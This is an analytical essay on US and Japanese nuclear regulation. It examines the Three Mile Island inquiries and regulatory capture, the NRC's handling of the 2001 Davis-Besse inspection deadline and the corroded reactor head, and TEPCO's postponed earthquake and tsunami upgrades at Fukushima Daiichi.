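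After the accident the agency moved quickly, and on 29 May 1979 its inspection office asked for an evaluation of seven concerns Creswell had raised. Mattson (1979), in *Safety Concerns*, assigned four to a task force on the lessons of the accident, two to another on bulletins and orders, and one to the Division of Operating Reactors, and asked for answers by 15 June. Any agency under that much scrutiny will find people for work it had neglected, but the NRC evidently had engineers who could assess Creswell's concerns, and before the accident nobody had the job of making sure they did.

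In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, also urged the company to warn its customers not to stop the injection pumps too early. The company had not passed on his advice when Unit 2's operators stopped their pumps. A wish to save money does not explain this silence very well, because a wrecked reactor would cost the company far more than a letter to its customers.

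### Why inspectors and event reports missed it

The NRC's Office of Inspection and Enforcement was responsible for checking whether licensees obeyed the rules. In 1978 the GAO reported that the office's inspectors did little testing of their own at construction sites, relied heavily on the utilities' self-evaluations, and did not routinely talk to the people doing the work. The Kemeny Commission found similar habits in inspections of operating plants. Shortly before the accident, Unit 2's principal inspector completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment.

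Such records rarely reveal a danger that the company has overlooked. In a 1978 survey commissioned by the NRC, most inspectors said their procedures were unclear and gave them too little technical guidance.

To learn about incidents, the office depended on Licensee Event Reports, in which utilities described and evaluated what had gone wrong at their own plants. The Kemeny Commission noted that utilities and manufacturers often had a strong financial reason not to look for problems that might lead to stricter requirements, partly because neither could be sure which of them would have to pay. A company can act on that motive without lying, because an incident can have more than one true explanation. Attributing an incident to a broken valve, which the company then has to repair, is much cheaper than concluding that its operators don't understand their instruments. That conclusion may require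 the company, and every other owner of the same type of reactor, to retrain operators and rewrite procedures.

A regulator can correct for this by comparing reports from different plants. If a dangerous misunderstanding leads to an incident once in 20 years at a typical plant, many people who work at a single plant will never see one. A regulator responsible for 60 plants will receive about three reports a year, and should notice the resemblance even if each company has blamed a different piece of equipment. But the NRC's inspectors made little effort to review the reports systematically and had no formal procedure for doing so. They relied on individuals to remember earlier events. The GAO had criticised the agency in 1978 for failing to search its operating experience for signs of danger, and the NRC had not corrected this by the time of the accident.

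Weak penalties gave companies little reason to fear the inspectors. Early in 1979 the GAO found cases in which the office had counted a continuing violation as a single one, taken too long to impose a fine, or reduced a fine to spare the licensee financial hardship. The law also limited fines, and the $155,000 that the NRC fined Unit 2's operator after the accident was the most it could then impose. Of the Commission's findings on inspection, the reduced fines look most like favouritism, although the Commission named no company that had lobbied for a lower fine.

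The inspection office investigated the accident and concluded that it would not have happened if the operators had followed their procedures for a loss of coolant. The Kemeny Commission pointed out that the operators had not known they were losing coolant, and that the procedures were inconsistent and misleading. The NRC's own instructions were also inconsistent. On 5 April 1979 it told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to keep at least two of the main coolant pumps running if the injection pumps came on. On 26 July it told them to switch the coolant pumps off. In August the inspection office listed the Unit 2 operators' failure to switch theirs off sooner as a possible violation, although no one had told them to do so until four months after the accident.

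### The verdict and the proposed replacement

In October 1979 the Kemeny Commission concluded that the NRC, with its "present organization, staff, and attitudes", could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It found that the agency was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given primary attention to safety as a whole, and that it had no overall system for evaluating its own regulations. The verdict was severe, but the causes it named all lay inside the agency.

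The remedies in *Commission Recommendations* mostly follow from that diagnosis. The Commission wanted to abolish the NRC's five-member leadership and put a single administrator in charge of a new agency. The President would appoint someone from outside the NRC to a long term, with the Senate's consent, but could dismiss that person at any time. The administrator would control the staff and ensure that the offices for research, operating experience and inspection communicated with one another. The main offices were not housed together at the time, and the Commission recommended that they share a building or group of buildings with the administrator.

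A separate oversight committee of up to 15 people would watch both the agency and the industry. The President would appoint experts in fields such as public health and emergency planning, at least one state governor, and members of the general public. The committee would have its own staff and report to the President and Congress at least once a year.

The Commission also wanted a stronger ACRS. The members would remain part-time, because full-time federal employment might compromise their independence, but they would have more staff and no longer have to review every application. They could raise any safety issue in a licensing case and require a formal answer. They could also start a rule-making on any generic issue they identified. With that power, the committee could have pursued its 1976 question about unlikely accidents after the NRC's staff set it aside.

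The Commission also recommended that the new agency set deadlines for settling generic issues and open items. Licensing boards would pursue any safety question, even if no party had raised it. A new Office of Hearing Counsel would take part in the formal hearings but stay out of the private negotiations between staff and applicants that usually came first. Inspectors would make major visits unannounced, and companies that failed to report new safety information would face substantial penalties. The agency would presume in favour of a safety improvement unless its costs clearly outweighed its benefits.

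The Office of Hearing Counsel and the oversight committee would have made it harder for companies to influence the regulator unobserved, but the single administrator would not have. An industry that wanted a favour would have had to persuade only one administrator instead of three of five commissioners, and an impatient President could have dismissed the administrator. The Commission accepted that risk because it thought the more urgent problem was that nobody ran the NRC.

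### Critics who wanted more

Many people thought the Commission had been too timid. The consumer advocate Nader, in *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, objected above all that it had not called for a moratorium on new plants. The Commission had warned that reforms would fail if the same organisations carried them out with the same attitudes. Nader concluded that licensing should stop until those organisations had changed. He wrote that transcripts of the Commission's meetings showed most of its 12 members favoured some kind of moratorium on construction but disagreed about the conditions. Citing unnamed sources, he blamed Kemeny for not leading them to a compromise.

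According to Nader, Kemeny answered that the regulators would simply declare the conditions met and lift the moratorium. Given the verdict the NRC had just received, this was a fair point. But a moratorium would have reversed the incentive that the generic-issue procedure created. Withholding new licences until the NRC reformed would have given companies a strong reason to press for change and to supply whatever information reform required.

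Nader also complained that the Commission had ignored citizens' access to the agency's decisions, particularly public funding for intervenors and protection for whistleblowers. He overstated this a little, since the Commission did ask for a "meaningful opportunity" for interested people to take part in rule-making, with enough time and technical material to rebut the agency's evidence. But it didn't offer them any money for lawyers or expert witnesses.

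His remaining objection was to the Commission's statement that the fundamental problems lay with people, not equipment. He argued that some machines put an unrealistic burden on their operators. Senator Gary Hart raised the same doubt at a joint hearing on 31 October 1979, asking whether plants had become too large and complex for anyone to operate and regulate safely, and whether smaller, simpler reactors would be worth their higher cost (U.S. Congress, *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident*, 1980). If this doubt was justified, even a well-run regulator might have mistakenly approved Unit 2.

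At the same hearing, Hart pointed to a gap in the Commission's reasoning. The Commission wanted new plants built as far from towns as possible, but it did not propose delaying pending applications for sites that failed this standard. Representative Morris Udall said he had opposed a moratorium before the accident because 400 reactor-years without a death had impressed him, but he now leaned towards a conditional one. Judging by their statements, neither he nor Hart was a lifelong opponent of nuclear power using the accident as a pretext.

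### What Carter and Congress accepted

The proposal for a single administrator had little support in Congress, at least at that hearing. Hart feared that the agency would lose the "diversity of views" that several commissioners provided. Representative Jonathan Bingham agreed with the Commission that the NRC had the wrong mindset, but he attributed it to the staff, most of whom had come from the AEC, and saw good reasons to keep several commissioners at the top. GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), an audit of the agency's first five years, offered Congress three options. A single administrator would end the leadership problem but could bring abrupt policy changes with each new appointee. A strengthened commission would preserve deliberation. Congress could also split the agency so that a commission made policy and an administrator carried it out.

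In December 1979 President Carter rejected the proposal for a single administrator, kept the five-member commission and replaced Joseph Hendrie as its chairman. His Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980, which Congress allowed to take effect, gave the chairman clear control over the agency's staff and left policy, rules and judicial decisions to all five commissioners. Carter also created a temporary oversight committee by executive order and appointed Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona and a former member of the Kemeny Commission, to lead it. The committee could advise and criticise, but the Kemeny Commission had wanted a permanent body.

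The House voted down a six-month moratorium on construction permits in November 1979. The NRC meanwhile paused licensing of new plants and did not issue another full-power operating licence until August 1980. In the NRC's authorisation act of June 1980, Congress raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000 and tied new operating licences to emergency planning. The ACRS received less power than the Kemeny Commission had proposed. A 1981 NRC rule allowed it to recommend a rule-making and required the NRC commissioners to reply in writing within 90 days, but the ACRS could not start a rule-making itself.

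The NRC also set up an office to analyse event reports from all plants, directly addressing what had gone wrong after Davis-Besse. The agency sped up an existing plan to station resident inspectors at the plants. Congress and the President did more about supervision, penalties and the chairman's authority than about outside scrutiny.

### The Rogovin report

The NRC had also ordered its own inquiry, and the Washington lawyer Mitchell Rogovin delivered the results in January 1980. Rogovin judged that the NRC lacked management rather than being badly managed, and he too recommended a single administrator. He thought the main weaknesses in reactor safety lay in management, both at the NRC and in the industry, and that better hardware would not fix them.

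He criticized the licensing hearings more harshly than the Kemeny Commission did. He called them a sham as a public forum for settling safety questions, and he wanted more help for the outsiders who took part. This partly addressed Nader's complaint.

The GAO published its audit the same month and reached a similar view, although Congress had asked it to review the agency's whole record rather than one accident. It found that the commissioners had failed to take control. They had set no measurable goals and, with few exceptions, let the staff decide when the agency needed a new policy and what it should contain. The GAO considered this lack of leadership the major cause of the agency's slow and cautious performance. It also found that the NRC relied too heavily on policies and procedures inherited from the AEC. Three inquiries with different sponsors thus reached much the same diagnosis,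 but their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because they drew on many of the same witnesses and documents.

### Was the NRC captured?

Carpenter and Moss's three-part test for capture requires a benchmark for the public interest, and the NRC's duty to protect public health and safety supplies one. Policy departed from that benchmark in the industry's favour more than once. The NRC delayed the diagnostic instruments, exempted older plants from newer requirements and reduced fines. These decisions saved companies money, and the inquiries judged that the agency's general approach made the public less safe.

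The case for regulatory capture fails at the remaining step, which is proving that the industry intended and caused these results. The delayed instruments are the only example with a named lobby and an official finding that its opposition had an effect. For the exemptions, the generic issues and the reduced fines, the Kemeny Commission gave evidence of what the NRC did, but much less of what any company did to bring it about.

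Davis-Besse helps distinguish between the possible explanations. If the industry had controlled the NRC, the agency should have acted fastest on warnings that cost companies little and slowest on expensive ones. An instruction not to stop the injection pumps while the reactor was losing water would have required only a letter and some training at each plant. No company had a reason to block it, and every owner of a Babcock & Wilcox reactor would have benefited. Yet the warning got lost at both the NRC and the manufacturer. Fragmented management and a habit of treating safety as a matter of equipment and compliance both explain this well.

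The agency could also be tough when it had a clear rule to apply. On 13 March 1979, two weeks before the accident, it ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in calculating how well their pipes would withstand an earthquake. The order cost the owners a great deal of money, and a regulator controlled by the industry would probably have found a reason to delay it.

The industry still bears some blame. Companies fought the instruments and kept the NRC ignorant by staying silent about their own mistakes. Cultural capture may also explain part of the pattern, but most of the staff had learned their sympathy for the industry at the AEC, under a dual mandate that Congress had imposed. The evidence best supports the view that the NRC of 1979 was badly run and too deferential, and that the industry's influence made it somewhat worse, but it does not establish capture in the strict sense.

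The Kemeny Commission's wish to abolish the NRC doesn't change this. Carpenter and Moss's case for replacing a captured regulator applies only where the industry has caused the damage, and the Commission blamed the NRC's organisation, staff and attitudes. If Bingham was right that the attitudes came with the staff, Carter's reforms dealt with those attitudes only indirectly, by giving the chairman more power over employees who mostly kept their jobs.

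## The reformed NRC and the corroded reactor head of 2002

In November 2001, twenty-two years after the Kemeny Commission's verdict, the NRC had to decide whether to shut down the Davis-Besse plant because of cracks that nobody had yet found there. Operators at Davis-Besse had made the same mistake in 1977 that the crew at Three Mile Island later made. NRC engineers wanted an inspection by the end of the year, which required shutting down the reactor. Its owner, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to keep it running until it was refuelled three months after that. The NRC settled on a date in between.

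### What had changed by 2001

After 1979 the NRC stationed at least two resident inspectors at each plant. It also came to rely more on probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how often each combination of failures would occur and how likely it is to damage the core. Previously, experts had used their judgement to choose the design-basis accidents and had required layers of protection against them. The new method could also cover combined failures like those at Three Mile Island. But Walker and Wellock report that in the 1980s the true risk of a core melt could have been ten times higher or lower than estimated.

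The industry wanted the NRC to use these methods to drop requirements that added little safety. In 1994 Towers Perrin, a consulting firm working for the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), called the NRC's approach "negative and punitive". Such complaints led the agency's overseers in Congress to demand more objective standards and more latitude for licensees, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). NEI's *The 25th Anniversary of the ROP and How Nuclear has Changed* recounts that the NRC then worked with NEI on a new system, held public meetings over two years and tested the system at eight plants. Under this Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, the NRC grades plants by colour, using inspectors' findings and figures that licensees report about themselves.

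The NRC also adopted a formal goal of reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden", which let officials weigh a licensee's costs as a matter of policy, provided that safety came first. But in 1991 it adopted a maintenance rule over the industry's objections, and later in the decade it refused to let the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut restart its reactors without a vote of the commissioners.

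### The industry's own inspectorate

The Kemeny Commission had urged the industry to police its own standards, and in 1979 the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to watch people at each plant and compare their work with best practice elsewhere. It then gives the company's chief executive a grade for the plant. INPO cannot take away a licence, so it relies on peer pressure. An executive is embarrassed when his peers learn that his plant is among the worst, and they know that an accident there could ruin their business too. A bad grade can also raise a company's insurance costs.

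INPO keeps its plant reports confidential so that employees will admit mistakes and visiting colleagues will criticise bluntly, without worrying about newspapers or lawsuits. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from the public because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. But confidentiality also means that outsiders cannot tell how strict INPO is. Davis-Besse's reactor lid corroded for at least four years before anyone noticed, and the public cannot check what INPO's teams told FirstEnergy during that time. INPO also works closely with the NRC, and the two jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's latest account of its nuclear safety under an international treaty.

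### Cracks at other plants

The reactor at Davis-Besse sits in a steel vessel with a removable lid, called the reactor head. The lid was about six inches thick, and 69 tubes, called nozzles, passed through it to guide the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel, so a thin layer of stainless steel lined the inside of the lid.

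Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators at four other reactors found cracked nozzles. A crack along the length of a nozzle usually leaks long before it becomes dangerous. A crack around the nozzle is more serious, because the pressure could eventually blow the nozzle out and the reactor would lose coolant through the hole. Two reactors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina had cracks around their nozzles.

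On 3 August 2001 the NRC sent a bulletin to the owners of all pressurised-water reactors, the type used at Davis-Besse. At twelve reactors, the nozzles had already cracked or were especially likely to. The NRC asked the owners of these reactors to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), a report by the NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal investigator, found that staff had chosen the deadline partly to spare owners undue expense and give them time to book scarce inspection equipment. One engineer said there was "no magical technical basis for it".

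By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only one of the twelve without an agreed date. FirstEnergy had sent photographs of the lid from earlier shutdowns, but they were too poor to be conclusive. It had also told the NRC what an extra shutdown would cost and warned that the shutdown might affect the winter electricity supply. The six other reactors from the same manufacturer all had cracks, and NRC staff told the company that Davis-Besse probably did too.

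On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office sent his superior a draft order to close the plant by the end of December. He wrote that without the inspection nobody could be sure the public had adequate protection. The agency's lawyers raised no legal objection, and the commissioners received the draft on 21 November.

### Two votes

On 27 November a senior NRC manager called FirstEnergy's president, told him about the draft order and asked what the company could do to avoid it. The next day the company offered to shut down by 16 February, six weeks earlier than it had planned. It also promised to run the reactor at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605 and to have an operator ready to respond to a loss of coolant.

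Between 12 and 16 NRC staff then met to discuss the offer. Three of them voted to go ahead with the shutdown order. The manager in charge called a second vote and asked only whether they expected a nozzle to blow out, or another serious event to occur, before 16 February, and nobody did. This test was much easier for the company to pass, because the director had asked in the draft order whether FirstEnergy had shown that the plant was safe, while the staff now had to say only whether an accident was likely within a few weeks.

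The three dissenters told the director that they didn't feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and on 29 November he accepted the offer. His staff told the commissioners' assistants that four of the agency's five safety principles were not explicitly met. The NRC did not give the company a written explanation of its decision until December 2002.

In GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), auditors and three academic consultants examined the risk estimate some officials had relied on. The NRC put the chance of a nozzle failing and draining coolant at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance of such an accident damaging the core at 1 in 370. Multiplied together, these give a risk of about 1 in 18,500 per year. That was about equal to the plant's existing risk of core damage from all other causes, and more than five times the increase the NRC would normally allow when a company asked to change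 its licence.

The NRC calculated a risk of about 1 in 200,000 for the extra seven weeks, although a proportional share of the annual figure comes to about 1 in 140,000. Even the lower risk was ten times the limit in the agency's guidance for relaxing a plant's technical rules. Officials replied that the risk was temporary and that they had accepted much higher risks elsewhere. They also disputed having used the seven-week figure, but it appears in the NRC's written assessment.

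More seriously, the consultants found that the NRC had left corrosion of the lid out of its calculation, which made the estimate too low. They also thought that a proper analysis of the uncertainty would have made the estimate's value doubtful. One official told the GAO that he had ignored the estimate, while others said they had largely relied on it.

### The hole in the lid

FirstEnergy shut the plant down on 16 February 2002. Inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Nine went through the nozzle wall and could leak, but the only crack running around a nozzle did not go all the way through. On 7 March, after clearing about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid, the company found a cavity beside one of the nozzles. It was about five inches long and up to five inches wide, and it went through all six inches of the lid's ordinary steel.

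Only the stainless-steel lining held back the pressurised water. The Inspector General put its thickness at about three-eighths of an inch, and the GAO at less than a third of an inch. The lining was not designed to hold that pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC later estimated that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months. Jan Strassma, an NRC spokesman, told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that the emergency systems could have kept the reactor cool if the lid had failed. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC's oversight, disputed that such systems would work at most American plants.

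The inspectors had missed several warnings. Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers cleaned boric acid out of the building's air coolers 28 times. Leakage that nobody could trace rose to several times its earlier rate but stayed below the NRC's limit of one gallon per minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons per minute, a fortieth of that limit.

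A FirstEnergy official said that one of the resident inspectors saw photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid during the 2000 refuelling. The inspector didn't remember them, but he told the GAO that he would not have thought them significant at the time. His presence at the plant helped little because he did not know what the rust might mean.

Others at the NRC did know about boric acid corrosion, which the agency had been aware of since at least 1979 and had warned licensees about in 1988. But in 1999 the agency closed the office it had created after Three Mile Island to learn from events across all plants, and moved the work elsewhere to save effort. A year later it dropped its rarely used procedure for inspecting corrosion programmes. Under the new oversight process, inspectors left problems they considered minor out of their reports. Davis-Besse received only green grades, the best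 available, until the company found the cavity.

### The Inspector General and the Commission

On 30 December 2002 the Inspector General concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. Staff had acknowledged considering the company's costs, and an internal memo showed that the director had discussed them with FirstEnergy's president. The director told investigators that the agency should consider the "business case" if it could reduce a company's burden while maintaining safety.

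The Inspector General also found that the NRC appeared to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although its regulations allowed it to act when it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. Some staff worried about defending a shutdown order in court without having seen a crack. But the director confirmed that FirstEnergy's president had told him the plant would shut down voluntarily before the deadline if NRC staff remained unconvinced, so a telephone call to the president would have been enough.

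The five commissioners rejected most of the report as "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" in a letter attached to the NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003). They replied that the staff had put safety first, that the bulletin had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and that the cracks were no worse than the staff had predicted. They conceded that the staff should have documented the decision sooner and made sure it understood the company's promises. The NRC had thought one operator would only watch for an accident, but FirstEnergy had planned to give the task to someone with other duties.

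The commissioners were right that nobody should judge the decision as though the staff had known about the cavity. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, obscured this when it wrote that the findings "validated" the staff's overruled concerns, which had been about cracks. But the commissioners gave too much weight to the staff's unanimity, since the staff agreed only after the question had changed. The inspection also confirmed that the plant had through-wall cracks, and its licence allowed no leakage from them.

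The GAO found no records supporting or refuting the Inspector General's finding about money. Costs clearly influenced the negotiation, but the evidence does not show that officials thought the plant was unsafe and let it run anyway.

### False statements and their price

The Inspector General and the GAO left FirstEnergy's conduct to other investigators. In April 2005 the NRC proposed fining the company $5.45 million, according to Public Citizen's *Nuclear's Fatal Flaws*. In a January 2006 agreement with the Justice Department, FirstEnergy admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC in the autumn of 2001 while trying to keep the plant open. The company agreed to pay $28 million, and prosecutors deferred the case against it. Juries later convicted two former employees of deceiving the NRC.

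The shutdown cost far more than these penalties. FirstEnergy spent about $640 million on repairs, operations and replacement electricity before the plant restarted in March 2004. Replacement electricity cost about $477,000 a day, so the NRC's proposed fine was equal to about eleven days of that expense. A company that expected to find serious damage would have saved money by inspecting early, but one that hoped to find none had more reason to wait, and the prospect of a fine did little to change that.

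### Capture, deception or a burden of proof

Deception helps explain why the corrosion stayed hidden. Company records indicated that workers had cleaned the lid in 2000, but they had left boric acid on it. An honest account would have given the NRC a much stronger reason to demand an immediate inspection. But NRC staff already distrusted the company's photographs and believed that the nozzles probably leaked, so the false statements only partly explain why the agency agreed to wait.

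FirstEnergy openly sought a delay and got about half of what it wanted. Carpenter and Moss require a pattern to establish capture, but this was one bargain over one plant, and ten of the other eleven vulnerable reactors met the December deadline. The industry's campaign for lighter oversight in the 1990s is a better candidate for capture because it had a clear aim and affected every plant. Its harm is harder to prove, however, because the corrosion began before the new oversight process did, and the NRC had already considered FirstEnergy a good performer under the old one.

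In a 2002 survey that Public Citizen describes, many NRC employees worried that private industry was gaining influence over the agency, and only slightly more than half felt safe speaking up. These responses are consistent with cultural capture and may explain why three dissenters decided not to object formally, but they do not show that companies had deliberately cultivated the agency's attitudes.

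The burden of proof best explains the decision. The GAO called the NRC's position a "Catch-22", because the agency wanted proof of a leak that it could get only by closing the plant. The Kemeny Commission had wanted a presumption in favour of safety improvements, but in 2001 the NRC's staff had to justify the deadline.

The commissioners' assistants asked why running on 5 January would be more dangerous than on 31 December. The NRC estimated that one more day added a risk of only about 1 in 6.8 million, so no regulator could have justified any particular deadline by the added danger of running slightly past it, and a company can make the same argument again the next day. The GAO recommended specific guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC replied that its existing guidance was sufficient.

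### Whether American plants became safer

No American power reactor has had a core melt since 1979. POGO quotes an NRC commissioner who said in 1985 that the agency saw about a 50-50 chance of another severe accident within twenty years. None occurred, which is encouraging but weak evidence, since the NRC had considered that outcome about as likely as an accident. Even if about 100 reactors each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of a core melt every year, the country would have roughly a one in three chance of going 23 years without one.

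Changes in how companies ran their plants are more informative. After Three Mile Island, operators trained more on simulators and the NRC tested them more strictly. The agency told the GAO that performance had improved over more than 25 years of operating experience. *Book Review*, a LessWrong article on Wellock's history of nuclear risk, concludes that safety and its regulation gradually improved despite many mistakes, largely because engineers learned to measure risk better. The NRC and Wellock, a historian it employs, have an interest in that conclusion, but the reforms give it some independent support.

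The regulator's share of the credit is less clear. POGO cites a GAO finding that licensees, not the NRC, first identified all 16 significant events that the agency reported for 1993. Companies may have become better at finding their own mistakes, partly through INPO, but a regulator that depends on them to do so will tend to miss problems at a company that stops looking.

At Davis-Besse, the NRC at least forced FirstEnergy to inspect the reactor lid sooner. The NRC then required more thorough lid inspections at other plants, and the GAO judged that severe corrosion of this kind was unlikely to recur soon. When the NRC let Davis-Besse restart with a new lid, it required FirstEnergy to have independent assessors examine the company's attitude to safety every year for five years.

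## How earthquake and tsunami upgrades at Fukushima Daiichi were put off

At 2.46 p.m. on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan and cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was running three of the plant's six reactors, and all three shut down automatically. Emergency diesel generators ran the cooling systems until a tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later. The water stood four to five metres deep around most of the main buildings, according to TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*. It ruined the seawater pumps, nearly all the generators and much of the wiring, and at Units 1 and 2 it disabled the batteries. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 overheated and melted over the next three days, hydrogen explosions wrecked the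 buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

A commission created by Japan's parliament, the Diet, called the accident "manmade" in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012). It concluded that TEPCO and its regulators could have foreseen every direct cause. They had known for years that the plant might need stronger protection against both earthquakes and tsunamis. Work on both had stalled in the same safety review, though one delay probably contributed more to the accident than the other.

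### Regulators inside the promoting ministry

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's nuclear plants from 2001. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. In the United States, the AEC had held both roles until Congress separated them in 1974. A separate advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), checked NISA's reviews and wrote the guidelines that NISA used to judge a plant's safety.

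Neither NISA nor the NSC had enough specialists. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations found that NISA had been too busy with other problems to build up its staff's expertise (*Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date*, 2011). The NSC relied on part-time advisers for technical questions.

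NISA also lacked a clear legal power to require backfitting. *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018), co-written by Diet commission chair Kiyoshi Kurokawa, explains that Japan had never created one. When the NSC tightened a guideline, NISA could tell companies to check their old plants against it, but no law obliged them to upgrade those plants to meet it. Parliament changed this only after the accident. The gap may have been narrower than it sounds, because the Electricity Business Act allowed the METI minister to order a company to make a plant comply with technical standards. People who had lost their homes later argued in court that the minister should have used this power.

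### The deadline that moved to 2016

TEPCO designed Units 1 to 3 in the 1960s for an area it believed had little seismic activity. The units had to withstand a ground acceleration of 265 gal, about 27 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, which the Diet commission called remarkably low.

In September 2006, after five years of work, the NSC issued a stricter guideline on earthquakes. NISA told every nuclear operator to reassess its existing plants against it, a process known as the backcheck. In March 2008, TEPCO sent NISA an interim report on Unit 5. TEPCO used a new ground acceleration figure of 600 gal, more than double the old one, and declared the unit safe. But it had assessed only the reactor building and seven of the many other structures and systems important to safety. NISA accepted the report in 2009, and that June TEPCO submitted similarly limited reports on the other five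 units.

The final reports were also due in June 2009, but TEPCO decided on its own to move that deadline to January 2016. The company already knew from the interim work that it would have to reinforce much of the plant to meet the new guideline. Yet the Diet commission found that TEPCO had made no reinforcements to Units 1 to 3 by March 2011.

TEPCO has defended the delay by pointing to the earthquake that hit its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, near Niigata, in July 2007. NISA then issued further instructions to the companies, and TEPCO revised its backcheck plan in December 2008. The earthquake justified some delay, because the shaking had been about twice as strong as expected and engineers needed to understand why before they recalculated anything else. It doesn't explain a delay of six and a half years, or why TEPCO didn't make the reinforcements it already knew it needed.

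NISA knew that the plant needed reinforcing and that the backcheck was late. It held that the operator should act on its own initiative, a stance the Diet commission called "tacit consent". Although NISA could not require backfitting, it could have announced that TEPCO had missed its deadline, or asked why the reactors should keep running in the meantime. TEPCO lost nothing by waiting, as was also true of the company in the case of the generic issues at Three Mile Island.

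The backcheck also covered tsunamis, and TEPCO's final report would have had to show that the plant could withstand any tsunami engineers could reasonably expect during the plant's lifetime, even a very unlikely one. By postponing the report, TEPCO put off the question of how high such a wave might be.

### Four metres and ten metres

When the government approved the plant between 1966 and 1972, TEPCO assumed that no tsunami would exceed 3.1 metres, a figure based on the 1960 Chilean tsunami. The company put the seawater cooling pumps on ground 4 metres above sea level and the reactor and turbine buildings on ground at 10 metres. According to *What is the Background of Fukushima Daiichi Accident?* (Kitamura, 2013), TEPCO's managers preferred a low site because pumping seawater up to the plant took less electricity.

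With this layout, a wave above 4 metres could disable the seawater pumps, and one above 10 metres could also flood the generators and batteries in the buildings. A wave slightly higher than 10 metres could therefore do far more damage than one slightly lower.

In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method, based partly on research by the power companies, for calculating the highest tsunami a nuclear plant should expect. The method gave 5.7 metres for Fukushima Daiichi, which TEPCO later recalculated as 6.1, and the company raised its emergency pumps to match. The engineers used only tsunamis with reliable written records, which went back just 300 or 400 years. If a great wave hits an area once in 1,000 years on average, there is about a two in three chance that 400 years of records will not include one. The society also gave no guidance on what to do about waves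 higher than the calculated maximum.

TEPCO sent NISA its results in March 2002, and NISA gave no specific instructions in response. The Diet commission found that NISA accepted the society's method as a standard without checking whether it was valid, even though the power companies had been improperly involved in choosing it.

Four months later, in July 2002, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, which assesses earthquake risks, contradicted one of the method's assumptions. It concluded that a magnitude 8 "tsunami earthquake" could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where nobody had ever recorded one.

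Seismologists disagreed about whether the earthquakes described in the 2002 assessment could happen off Fukushima. In *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, part of its final report, the government's Investigation Committee describes interviews with several of them. Some thought that such earthquakes happened only in particular stretches of the trench. Kunihiko Shimazaki replied that the historical record was too short to rule out Fukushima. A government disaster council left the scenario out of its own planning in 2006, and hardly any seismologist expected a magnitude 9 earthquake there. TEPCO therefore had some expert support for doubting the assessment. But the doubters had not shown that the sea off Fukushima was safe, and a nuclear operator has more reason than most to guard against a danger that experts cannot exclude.

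From 2006, NISA and TEPCO knew from information they had shared that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cut off all electricity at Fukushima Daiichi. They also knew that a wave higher than the civil engineers' estimate could disable the seawater pumps and lead to core damage. NISA neither published this information nor kept records of it, so no outsider could ask what NISA was doing about the problem.

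### TEPCO's estimate of 15.7 metres

TEPCO's own tsunami specialists wanted to act. Evidence from later trials, described in the journalist Toshihiro Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance*, shows that around December 2007 they decided to use the government's 2002 assessment in the backcheck. In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that, under this assessment, a wave could reach 15.7 metres. The specialists began to study a breakwater and a seawall.

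The specialists' superiors resisted. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the second most senior manager in the department, told prosecutors that he found the estimated tsunami height uncomfortable and thought it unrealistic to build defences against such a wave, though he admitted he had no particular scientific grounds. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and to keep the old design height until it answered. Toshiaki Sakai, one of the specialists' managers, regarded this as "buying time", and another, Makoto Takao, testified that he "lost heart".

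The decision made it hard to start any other work. In 2009 the specialists proposed a team from several departments to plan countermeasures. When Sakai raised the subject with the manager responsible for making equipment earthquake-resistant, the manager asked how he could take the problem to manufacturers, who were already very busy, without a settled water level. Sakai thought the objection was reasonable. TEPCO would not design defences until it had set a water level, which it would not do before the society finished its study.

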